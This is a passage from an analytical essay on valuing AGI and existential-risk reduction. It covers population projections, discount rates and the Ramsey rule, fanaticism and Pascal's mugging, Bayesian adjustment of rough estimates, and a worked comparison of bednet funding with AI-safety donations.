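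The third error Thorstad identifies is assuming that people will fill all the space they could live in. Birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if they settle at 1.66 worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without any catastrophe. That is thousands of times fewer than Newberry's estimate for Earth. But the projection requires low birth rates to persist for many centuries, and AGI could change them by making childcare cheap or ageing treatable. Thorstad adds that digital minds designed to value expansion might fill much more of the available space than humans would.

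He also applies this point to Tarsney's model. If settlers need 1,000 years to develop each new planet before moving to a star five light years away, settlement spreads at 0.5 percent of the speed of light. The safety grant then beats the health grant only if cancelling events are rarer than about one every 69,000 years, compared with one every 7,400 years at Tarsney's speed.

### When nobody knows the risk

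A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, objects that Thorstad treats the risk as both constant and known. Some dangers, such as asteroids, threaten humanity continually. Superintelligence might kill everyone when it first appears but pose little danger afterwards if humanity survives. If so, people face that risk once, and counting it again in each of thousands of centuries greatly exaggerates it.

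Uncertainty about a constant extinction risk also makes long survival more likely than the average risk implies. The British government's Stern Review of climate change used a risk of 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggests a tenth of that risk, which gives a 37 percent chance. Someone who finds the two equally plausible should put the chance of survival at 18 percent. Averaging the two risks first, to get 0.055 percent a year, would wrongly suggest a chance of 0.4 percent.

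The same reasoning applies to the time of perils. The reply gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that something, perhaps a benevolent superintelligence, will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that, after two dangerous centuries, the risk falls to 0.0001 percent per century, and that otherwise it stays at 20 percent per century forever. A 5 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 400v, or 8,000 times what it would be worth if the danger were certain to be permanent.

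When a commenter asked why the chance should be 5 percent and not 0.5 or 50, the reply's author said it was a subjective judgement. At 0.5 percent, the cut would still be worth about 40v. The hopeful scenario accounts for most of the value unless its probability is below about 1 in 160,000, so Thorstad's argument needs much stronger evidence than doubts about whether the danger will end.

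## How discounting changes the total

Governments usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* sets a rate of 3.5 percent a year, after inflation, for short-term public projects in the UK. At that rate, a benefit that arrives in 20 years counts for about half as much as the same benefit today. A benefit that arrives after the millions of years it would take to settle other galaxies counts for almost nothing. How much AGI is worth therefore depends heavily on whether discounting is justified and at what rate.

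### The Ramsey rule

The Treasury's rate comes from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published its basic form in 1928:

discount rate = δ + γ × g + L

Here δ is pure time preference (the discount for lateness alone), γ is the risk-aversion coefficient, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. L is an allowance for risk that the Treasury adds to Ramsey's rule. With the British values, the discount rate is 0.5 + 1 × 2 + 1 = 3.5 percent.

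Suppose a new road will bring £100 of benefits in 30 years. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people will be 1.8 times as rich by then, and with a γ of 1 an extra pound will be worth 55 percent as much to them as it is to people today. That reduces the benefit to £55. A 1 percent yearly chance that something makes the road useless reduces it to £41. Pure time preference of 0.5 percent a year, which discounts benefits only because people have to wait for them, then reduces it to £35.

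These reasons don't apply equally to every benefit. An extra pound matters less to someone who is richer, but her life matters no less. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) explain that the Treasury discounts health at only 1.5 percent because the rate for health leaves out the term for rising wealth. Thorstad's and Tarsney's calculations already include the chance that humanity dies out before a benefit arrives, so a discount rate that also allowed for that risk would count it twice.

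AGI could also change the discount rate. If it made consumption grow by 10 percent a year, the wealth term would be 10 percent with a γ of 1 and 20 percent with a γ of 2. The term would be this high because people would soon be so rich that extra money would hardly matter to them. Jones's utility function already captures this effect, so someone who uses it should not discount for wealth again. Freeman and Groom advise against using any standard rate for the largest projects, which may affect the whole economy's growth rate.

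### What a constant rate does to astronomical numbers

For future lives, then, the only reason left to discount is pure time preference. At a yearly rate r, a good of N lives becomes worth less than one present life after

ln N / ln(1 + r) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to some of the earlier estimates.

| Number of future lives | 3% a year | 1% a year | 0.1% a year |
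|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 1,100 years | 3,200 years | 32,000 years |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,800 years | 5,300 years | 53,000 years |
| 10<sup>38</sup> | 3,000 years | 8,800 years | 88,000 years |
| 10<sup>58</sup> | 4,500 years | 13,400 years | 134,000 years |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the present value of a benefit falls by a factor of ten for every 78 years it is delayed. Raising the number of lives from 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>58</sup> therefore makes the break-even date only about 2,700 years later.

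Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>23</sup> people is based on the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, which lie up to tens of millions of light-years away. If those people live 50 million years from now, their lives are together worth more than one present life only if the discount rate is below about 0.0001 percent a year. Even at 0.1 percent, their combined value would fall below that of one present life in less time than light takes to cross the Milky Way.

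Bostrom wrote in *Astronomical Waste* that his conclusion would survive "some degree of time-discounting". For distant galaxies, it survives a constant discount rate only if that rate is minuscule. But a large population could exist much closer and sooner. By his figures, the Sun alone could power about 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds. If AGI made that possible in 200 years, those minds would be worth about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> present lives at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. This scenario requires extremely fast engineering and conscious digital minds, but it shows that at ordinary discount rates, when a large population arrives matters far more than how many galaxies it eventually reaches.

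Bostrom's other conclusion, that safety matters far more than speed, is more fragile. With a constant discount rate r, delaying the whole future by d years loses a fraction of about r × d of its value, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point makes up for a delay of d years, where

d = 0.01 / r

With discounting, the longest delay worth accepting to cut existential risk by one percentage point is about ten years at an annual rate of 0.1 percent, one year at 1 percent and four months at 3 percent. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years requires a rate of one ten-millionth of a percent.

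### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey himself thought δ should be zero. He called the practice of discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

The economist Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit developed this view in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They argue that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space, so a death that is certain to happen in 300 years is as bad as one tomorrow. Later benefits are often less certain, and later people are often richer, but neither uncertainty nor wealth changes at a fixed percentage a year, and people can allow for each directly.

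Compounding makes even low rates hard to defend. A Roman in the year 26 who discounted at 1 percent a year should have preferred saving one of his contemporaries to saving 440 million people today. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the same reasoning applies when we compare ourselves with people 2,000 years from now.

### The case for it

One argument for a positive rate of pure time preference is that people are impatient, and a democratic government should arguably respect that. Freeman and Groom report that models fitted to market data often imply a rate of 1 to 1.5 percent, but they don't think these figures reveal the right rate for public decisions. Someone who spends their savings now makes only their own later life worse, whereas a government that discounts future lives makes the choice for other people, who can't vote on it.

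With a rate of zero, the present generation can also have to save a great deal. Suppose every dollar of capital earns 5 percent a year, however much people invest. Under the Ramsey rule, without the allowance for risk, consumption should then grow at (5 − δ)/γ percent a year. If δ is zero and γ is 2, that is 2.5 percent, and people would have to save half their income forever, compared with only a fifth if δ were 3 percent.

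Critics reply that a sacrifice being too much to ask is a reason not to require it, but doesn't make the benefit to later generations any smaller. Pure time preference is also a crude way to limit sacrifice. At the British value of 0.5 percent, people in this example would still have to save 45 percent of their income.

*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive discount rate as a way to account for outcomes that a model leaves out, and suggests that this also helps with the problem of excessive demands. Such a rate is a discount for risk, so it should fall if the risk falls.

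The most interesting moral argument for a positive discount rate appeals to partiality. Most people think a parent may favour her own child over a stranger, and each generation might likewise be permitted to favour itself and its children over distant descendants. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers widely favour a zero rate partly because they have neglected such reasons.

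Parfit objected that partiality may allow someone to give her own child a larger benefit, but doesn't allow her to cause grave harm to strangers. He also argued that partiality should level off, because even a complete stranger counts for something. If the discount levels off when people in the distant future count for a thousandth as much as people today, 10<sup>23</sup> future lives are still worth 10<sup>20</sup> present ones. So a discount that levels off like this would leave Bostrom's conclusions intact, including the priority of safety over speed.

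### Why uncertainty lowers the rate over time

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for more distant benefits. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth £370,000 today at 1 percent and £7,600 at 5 percent. The average of these two values is about £189,000, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7 percent. The average rate, 3 percent, would give only £52,000.

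| Years until the benefit arrives | Single rate that gives the same value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |

Eventually, the benefit discounted at the higher rate adds almost nothing to the average, so the lower rate determines the result. The same happens when averaging two possible extinction risks, as in the example based on Ng's figures.

How fast the discount rate should fall depends on the evidence for lasting differences in growth. Freeman and Groom studied British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary booms and recessions pass too quickly to affect the long-term rate much, but the possibility of a permanent shift to slower growth lowers it. They estimate that the rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and little after that.

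Even if the discount rate falls to 0.1 percent and stays there, 10<sup>23</sup> lives in distant galaxies 50 million years from now are worth far less than one life today. The rate would have to fall almost to zero for those lives to add much to the total. For example, if a benefit after t years is divided by 1 + 0.03t, the yearly discount rate starts at about 3 percent and shrinks towards zero. Those lives are then worth about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> present ones.

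Someone could also apply Weitzman's reasoning to pure time preference. If there is a 1 percent chance that δ should be zero, 10<sup>23</sup> future lives are worth at least 10<sup>21</sup> present ones, whatever the other possible rates. However, this treats a moral disagreement like uncertainty about economic growth. Philosophers dispute whether people should average over moral views in this way. If people do, the view that assigns the largest numbers will dominate the average even when they think it is probably wrong.

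### What experts recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked economists who had published on discounting which rate governments should use for projects that affect later generations. The approximately 180 who gave figures recommended rates from 0 to 10 percent, with a median of 2 percent, and more than three quarters found 2 percent acceptable. These rates are for benefits that are certain to arrive, so they don't account for a project's own risk.

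The experts disagreed more about pure time preference, despite their apparent agreement on 2 percent. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the average was 1.1 percent. Freeman and Groom cite a later survey in which the median philosopher chose zero. These differences have little effect on the value of a railway, but they determine whether distant galaxies matter to the total. At 0.5 percent a year, 10<sup>23</sup> lives more than about 10,600 years from now are worth less than one present life.

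The Ramsey rule explains only part of what the experts recommended. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own values for δ, γ and g into the rule, the average result was 3.5 percent, but the experts recommended 2.3 percent on average. Experts who mentioned uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature in their comments tended to recommend lower rates.

### What governments use

The table gives some of the official rates that Freeman and Groom list, along with their proposals for the UK. The last column applies each rate to the years it covers.

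| Country | First decades | Later years | Value today of 100 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, current | 3.5% | 3% from year 31, 2.5% from year 76 | 5.1 |
| UK, proposed | 3% | 2.5% from year 31, 2.25% from year 76 | 7.8 |
| UK, proposed for disaster protection | 1.5% | 1% from year 31, 0.75% from year 76 | 34 |
| Norway | 4% | 3% from year 41, 2% from year 76 | 4.5 |
| Ireland | 4% | 3.5% from year 31, 3% from year 61 | 3.4 |
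| Australia | 7% | 5.4% from year 31, 4.8% from year 76 | 0.4 |
| United States | 3% and 7% | mostly no change | 5.2 and 0.1 |

The proposed discount rate for disaster protection is lower because programmes such as pandemic preparedness help most when people are in desperate need. By the same reasoning, a low rate might also be appropriate for a measure against AI catastrophes.

The American rates are high partly because the 7 percent rate reflects the return on private investment. When a government taxes a company, it takes money the company could have invested, so the public project should earn at least as much as that investment would have. This reasoning makes sense for money but much less for lives, because a life saved today can't be invested to produce more lives later.

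Politics also affects the discount rate. American guidance from 2023 set a rate of 2 percent, falling to 1.1 percent for effects in the 2160s, according to an explanation published by the American Economic Association. The White House withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) did the same for the guidance on federal programmes, restoring a version from 1992. At 2 percent, $100 in a century is worth $14 today, and at 7 percent it is worth 12 cents.

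Official discount rates are a poor guide to the value of the far future, because governments chose them to evaluate roads, hospitals and regulations. HM Treasury has limited its standard calculations to 125 years since 2018, and Freeman and Groom recommend analysing people's welfare directly for effects beyond that.

### Benefits within decades

Discounting has much less effect on the benefits that AGI might bring within a few decades. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life saved 20 years from now counts for 55 percent as much as one saved today, and at 1 percent it counts for 82 percent as much. At the 3 percent rate, a medical treatment that AGI makes available in 20 years would therefore need to save only 1.8 times as many lives as a vaccination programme today to be worth as much.

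Benefits that last for centuries lose more of their value to discounting, as Bostrom's 1,400-year lives did at 3 percent. But higher incomes and better health would help people as soon as AGI produced them. If AGI brings a permanent, steady gain in wellbeing that starts in 20 years, 91 percent of the gain's discounted value comes within the next 100 years at a discount rate of 3 percent. The share falls to 55 percent at a rate of 1 percent, and to 8 percent at 0.1 percent.

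Discounting also reduces the losses from a failed AGI. If population and wellbeing stayed at today's level, all future human life would be worth about 33 times this year's at a discount rate of 3 percent, compared with a billion times for a billion-year future without discounting. At 3 percent, extinction would be bad mainly for its effect on people now alive and their children. A lower rate gives the lost future more weight, which is why Jones's lower discount rate made extinction risks less acceptable when AI raised only incomes. Someone who discounts at 3 percent can ignore distant galaxies but still has to weigh several decades of better medicine and higher incomes against the chance that AGI kills everyone.

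## Whether small chances of enormous value should decide

For someone who does not discount the future, a tiny chance of a very large population can outweigh anything vaccines could achieve. Suppose an action has a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of bringing about Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup> digital lives. Its expected value is 10<sup>18</sup> lives, a billion times that of saving a billion people for certain, even though the action will almost certainly achieve nothing. Its expected value would be the higher of the two as long as its chance of success was above 10<sup>−29</sup>. Chances this small come up in serious work. Tarsney's case for his safety grant, for example, could rest on a chance of 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup>.

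### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him many times its value the next day. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, however generous the promise is. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days, against a loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

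Pascal's mistake may be to give the same probability to every promise. If each tenfold increase in the promise made it a hundred times less believable, larger promises would be worth less to him. But nothing guarantees that probabilities fall this fast. Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who does not rely on magic. He asks for a drink in a pub, citing research on existential risk and the minute chance that an everyday act affects humanity's future.

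Fanaticism is the view that, however small the chance of winning and however good the certain alternative, some finite prize is big enough to make the gamble better, so people should accept it. Anyone who maximises expected value must accept this view if value has no upper limit, as the total view implies.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Giving up expected value theory does not solve the problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9 percent probability of working. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

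| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> |

Every trade looks like an improvement, since it gives up very little probability for ten times as much life. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B and B is better than A, C is better than A), then the last ticket is better than the first, even though a man who makes all the trades will almost certainly die that night.

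That leaves three options. He can accept that the last ticket is best, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. He can be timid, refusing at some point to accept even a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for any prize, however large. Or he can deny that "better than" is transitive. In that case he might prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, and pay a little for each swap until he had his original ticket again but less money.

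Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity is hard to sustain, though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a timid person thinks a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number. Changing the first gamble to a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1 percent chance of saving 999 surely improves it, because the likelier prize becomes ten times as large and the less likely one shrinks by only one life. After 1,000 such changes, the gamble offers a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives and otherwise saves no one. If every step was an improvement, this gamble is better than the original, which the timid person denied.

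### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) argues that people should accept the gamble. His example is a donor with $2,000. The money could buy bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or it could fund research into computers made from positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy people live. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

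One of his arguments is about scale. Suppose someone thinks that a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>21</sup> people is better than saving one person for certain, but that no prize at those odds is better than saving 1,000 for certain. Multiplying both sides of the first comparison by 1,000 gives a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>24</sup> people against saving 1,000 for certain. She no longer prefers the gamble, although only the scale has changed. She could avoid this by holding that no prize at those odds is better than even a small certain good, such as a minute of mild pleasure. But then, somewhere between 10<sup>−20</sup> and certainty, an imperceptible difference in probability would have to matter more than any difference in the number of lives.

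One of Wilkinson's arguments uses the ancient Indus Valley, whose history is poorly known. A donor who cares about the total value of the world is unsure of that total, partly because she does not know how well people lived there. Saving one life for certain adds the value of one life to the total, however large the total is. If her uncertainty is wide enough, this hardly changes the probability that the total exceeds any given level. A one in a billion chance of an enormous gain can raise that probability by more, at every level. The gamble is then better even by the very weak rule that an option is better if it gives a higher probability of reaching every level of value.

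But suppose she could first spend years studying the Indus Valley and learn exactly how well people lived there. If she rejects fanaticism, then whatever she learns, she will prefer to save the one life, or at least not prefer the gamble. So she has to take the gamble now, even though she knows that anything she could learn would make her stop preferring it.

The argument requires uncertainty in which extreme values are much more likely than under an ordinary bell curve. In Wilkinson's example, the spread must also be at least the certain benefit divided by the probability of the prize. If the certain benefit is one life and the chance of the prize is one in a billion, the spread must be at least a billion lives. For a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance, it must be at least 10<sup>20</sup> lives, far more than the history of one valley could involve. Wilkinson cites an argument by Tarsney that uncertainty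 about the number of inhabited planets is enough for chances down to one in a billion, and probably lower.

Fanatics also make judgements that nothing they could learn would support. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Suppose a fanatic holds one such gamble and could swap it for another just like it. Whatever prize hers gave, she would wish she had swapped, even though the two gambles are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every form of recklessness leads to a problem of this kind or violates an even more compelling principle.

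Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. If a large enough finite prize makes any chance worth taking, however small, then so does an infinite prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything looking for infinite value, even though they are almost certain it is impossible. By this reasoning, the benefit of an AGI that made everyone healthy and rich would be negligible compared with the slightest change in the chance of finding infinite value.

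### Three ways to refuse the gamble

The simplest way to keep small chances of enormous value from deciding is to ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people live only once. Someone who takes the same bet thousands of times can expect the average result to come close to the bet's expected value, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance.

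Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, replies that people should think about whole series of decisions, over which all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value. Wilkinson adds that in ethics the series includes everyone's decisions. This argument works well for moderate risks but less well for tiny probabilities. If every second for a century 8 billion people each took a separate gamble with a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of winning, the chance that anyone ever won would be only about 22 percent.

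Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities is hard to justify. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, reports that the Marquis de Condorcet set the threshold at about 10<sup>−5</sup>, Émile Borel at 10<sup>−6</sup> and Monton at 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 51 times in a row. At Monton's threshold, a 10<sup>−15</sup> chance of 10<sup>38</sup> lives still counts in full, as 10<sup>23</sup> expected lives. His rule therefore rejects the mugger's offer, which had a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup>, but not a slightly more believable offer.

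The rule also depends on how finely people describe the possible outcomes. Ten more years of life could unfold in countless ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and nobody should ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Under that version, if the chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives is just below the threshold, it is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one life. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to fanatical verdicts again or to circular preferences.

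Another way to keep tiny chances from deciding is to cap the total value of the world, much as Jones's utility function caps the benefits of consumption. Suppose each extra life adds less value than the last, and no number of lives is worth more than 10<sup>12</sup> lives at today's value. A 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of any future is then worth at most a hundred-millionth of a life. The chance would have to be more than 1 in 1,000 to beat saving a billion people for certain.

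A ceiling on value makes the worth of good deeds depend on irrelevant facts. If distant galaxies are already full of happy people, the world is close to the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost no value. A ceiling can also make people absurdly cautious. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. The first gives 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10<sup>80</sup> years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10<sup>10</sup> years is already close enough to the ceiling, the first toss is better.

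A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because the trillionth person in agony seems to suffer as much as the first. But without such a limit, a tiny chance of astronomical suffering can dominate a decision, just as a tiny chance of astronomical happiness can.

Ordinary risk aversion is the mildest way to avoid letting small chances of enormous value decide, but it is not enough. It can be represented by valuing outcomes by the square root of the number of lives, or, based on a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, by giving small probabilities less weight, for example by squaring them. The table applies each rule to the gamble from the start of this section and to one with Bostrom's later figure of 10<sup>58</sup> lives.

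| Rule | Saving 10<sup>9</sup> for certain | 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of 10<sup>58</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Square root of lives | 32,000 | 0.1 | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Squared probability | 10<sup>9</sup> | 0.01 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Ceiling of 10<sup>12</sup> lives | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> |
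| Ignore chances below 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 0 | 0 |

An agent with either form of risk aversion would reject the smaller gamble but accept the larger one. Risk aversion only raises the payoff needed to justify the gamble, and a large enough estimate of the future's value can always meet that requirement.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that always refusing such gambles conflicts with very plausible principles, but that the positive case for fanaticism needs more contentious ones. It suggests that people who dislike fanaticism could therefore treat the gamble and the sure thing as not fully comparable and permit either choice. This compromise avoids the worst results on both sides, but it gives little help to someone deciding where to send money.

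### When the estimate itself is unreliable

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects to trusting the probabilities and values that the discussion so far has taken as given. His argument, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), is compatible with maximising expected value, but he thinks people who multiply a guessed probability by a guessed benefit have calculated it wrongly.

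His example is a website that ranks beers. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66, then adds the real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. The less evidence there is, the closer the score stays to the average.

The same method works for charities. It starts from a prior, which is what someone would expect of an action before seeing the estimate, and combines the two according to how reliable each is. Dario Amodei, long before he headed Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, then

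adjusted value = (M / V + X / E) / (1 / V + 1 / E)

Here M and V are the prior's mean and variance, X is the estimate, and E is the variance of the estimate's error. Variance measures spread and is the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the adjusted value is 9.9, so the estimate survives almost intact. If it is 1, the adjusted value is 5. But a very rough estimate may have an error as large as the estimate itself. The variance of the error is then X<sup>2</sup>, and the formula becomes

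adjusted value = X / (1 + X<sup>2</sup>)

| Estimate X | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>−18</sup> |

Once an estimate X exceeds 1, increasing it further makes it count for less. The more common way of being cautious is to assume a 99.99 percent chance that the estimate is worthless, but this leaves an expected value of 0.0001 × X, which still grows without limit as X grows.

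The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that a bell curve is the wrong prior for such cases. It gives a value ten standard deviations above the average a chance of less than one in 10<sup>22</sup>, so it all but rules out astronomical values before anyone looks at the evidence. If very large effects are rare but not that rare, the adjustment is smaller, and bold estimates need not count for less. Ord seems right about the mathematics, but his reply doesn't make rough estimates reliable. The disagreement then depends on how often actions have enormous effects, and there is very little data on that.

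Karnofsky did not think he had ruled out work on existential risk. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, he wrote that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a cause nor shows that it is a good one.

Comparing many options makes the problem worse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. In one example, three options are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option then falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 100 such options, the average shortfall is about 2.5.

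The curse favours the least reliable estimate. Suppose the estimates for nine well-studied health programmes have standard errors of 1, the estimate for a speculative AI project has a standard error of 100, and all ten are actually worth 0. The AI project ranks first almost half the time, and when it does, its estimate averages about 80. Smith and Winkler's remedy is the same kind of adjustment as Karnofsky's. The adjustment should be largest for a benefit that AGI might bring in a million years, and smaller for the benefit of a vaccine, which researchers can check in a trial.

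### Is AI a long shot?

Many people who worry about AI reject the comparison with Pascal's mugging, because they think AI is quite likely to transform the world and the chance of it going badly is not tiny. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, with AI as the largest part, and Thorstad describes estimates of 10 to 20 percent as typical of the case for working on such risks. It is not fanatical to take risks of that size seriously.

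This reply succeeds for a government or a leading AI company that has to decide whether to launch AGI. That decision could change the probability of a good outcome by a percentage point or more, so the break-even formula from the start of this report applies without relying on tiny probabilities. A donor's position is different because, although AI may have a 50% chance of transforming the world, the donor's money will almost certainly not affect how it does so.

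In a passage Thorstad quotes, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They point out that people wear a helmet or a seat belt against smaller risks, such as the about one in a million chance of dying while cycling 35 miles. Tarsney's deliberately low figure, which covers extinction from any cause, is far smaller. The table assumes that the chance is proportional to the amount spent.

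| Amount | Greaves and MacAskill | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| $1 million | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| $2,000 | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> |

By the higher estimate, even a one-dollar donation has a chance above Monton's threshold, but a donor would need to give $100 million to reach Borel's. By Tarsney's estimate, any donation under $25,000 falls below Monton's threshold.

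An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Pascal's mugging*, compares donations that have a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe to voting. One vote almost never decides an election, although the votes together always do. If a thousand people each ignored the 10<sup>−8</sup> chance that their $1 million would help, they would together give up a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping, which few of them would want to dismiss. The chances do not add up in this way when people hand their wallets to muggers. This is a strong reason to judge small contributions as parts of a larger effort, provided that the larger effort exists and does more good than harm. If a donation is as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it, the two chances cancel, however much is at stake.

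Thorstad objects that the astronomical totals require much more than a chance of averting a catastrophe. The risk has to be high now, fall within a few centuries, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and stay low for perhaps a billion years. If each of these four claims had a 10 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 1 in 10,000. At 1 percent each, it would be 10<sup>−8</sup>. Multiplying this by the 10<sup>−8</sup> chance that spending $1 million averts the catastrophe gives 10<sup>−16</sup>, which is below even Monton's threshold.

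The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argued that a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad answered that anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone must listen to endless Christmas carols, and that most such scenarios deserve probabilities far below 1 percent. Yetter-Chappell replied that he was explaining how expected value works, and that the carol scenario is much less credible than a temporary period of danger. Both points are fair, since a small probability can be enough but has to be supported with reasons.

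### Bednets or AI safety

The positions can be compared on a choice between two ways to spend $1 million. Wilkinson cites a 2019 GiveWell estimate that bednets prevent one young child's death for every $3,710 spent, so $1 million saves about 270 children. Suppose the same money has a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people now alive.

Counting only those people, the AI money saves 80 lives in expectation, fewer than the bednets. It would save more than the bednets if its chance of success were above about 1 in 30 million. This comparison involves no enormous numbers, so fanatics and their critics can agree on it if they trust the estimate.

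Counting Newberry's 10<sup>14</sup> future lives on Earth as well, the AI money is worth a million lives, and anyone who maximises expected value should prefer it. Most of the alternatives depend on a number that nobody knows how to choose:

- Ignoring small chances favours the bednets with Borel's threshold and the AI money with Monton's.
- A ceiling on value favours the bednets only if it is below about 27 billion lives.
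- Square roots and squared probabilities both favour the bednets unless the future holds more than about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> lives.

Karnofsky's adjustment strongly favours the bednets if the AI estimate is as rough as it looks. If a donor's prior for the number of lives $1 million saves has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 270, and the AI estimate of a million lives has a standard error of a million, the adjusted estimate is about 0.07 of a life. Unlike the other rules, this one would give a different result if researchers found better evidence that the money reduces the risk.

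## What AI adds compared with other uses of money and time

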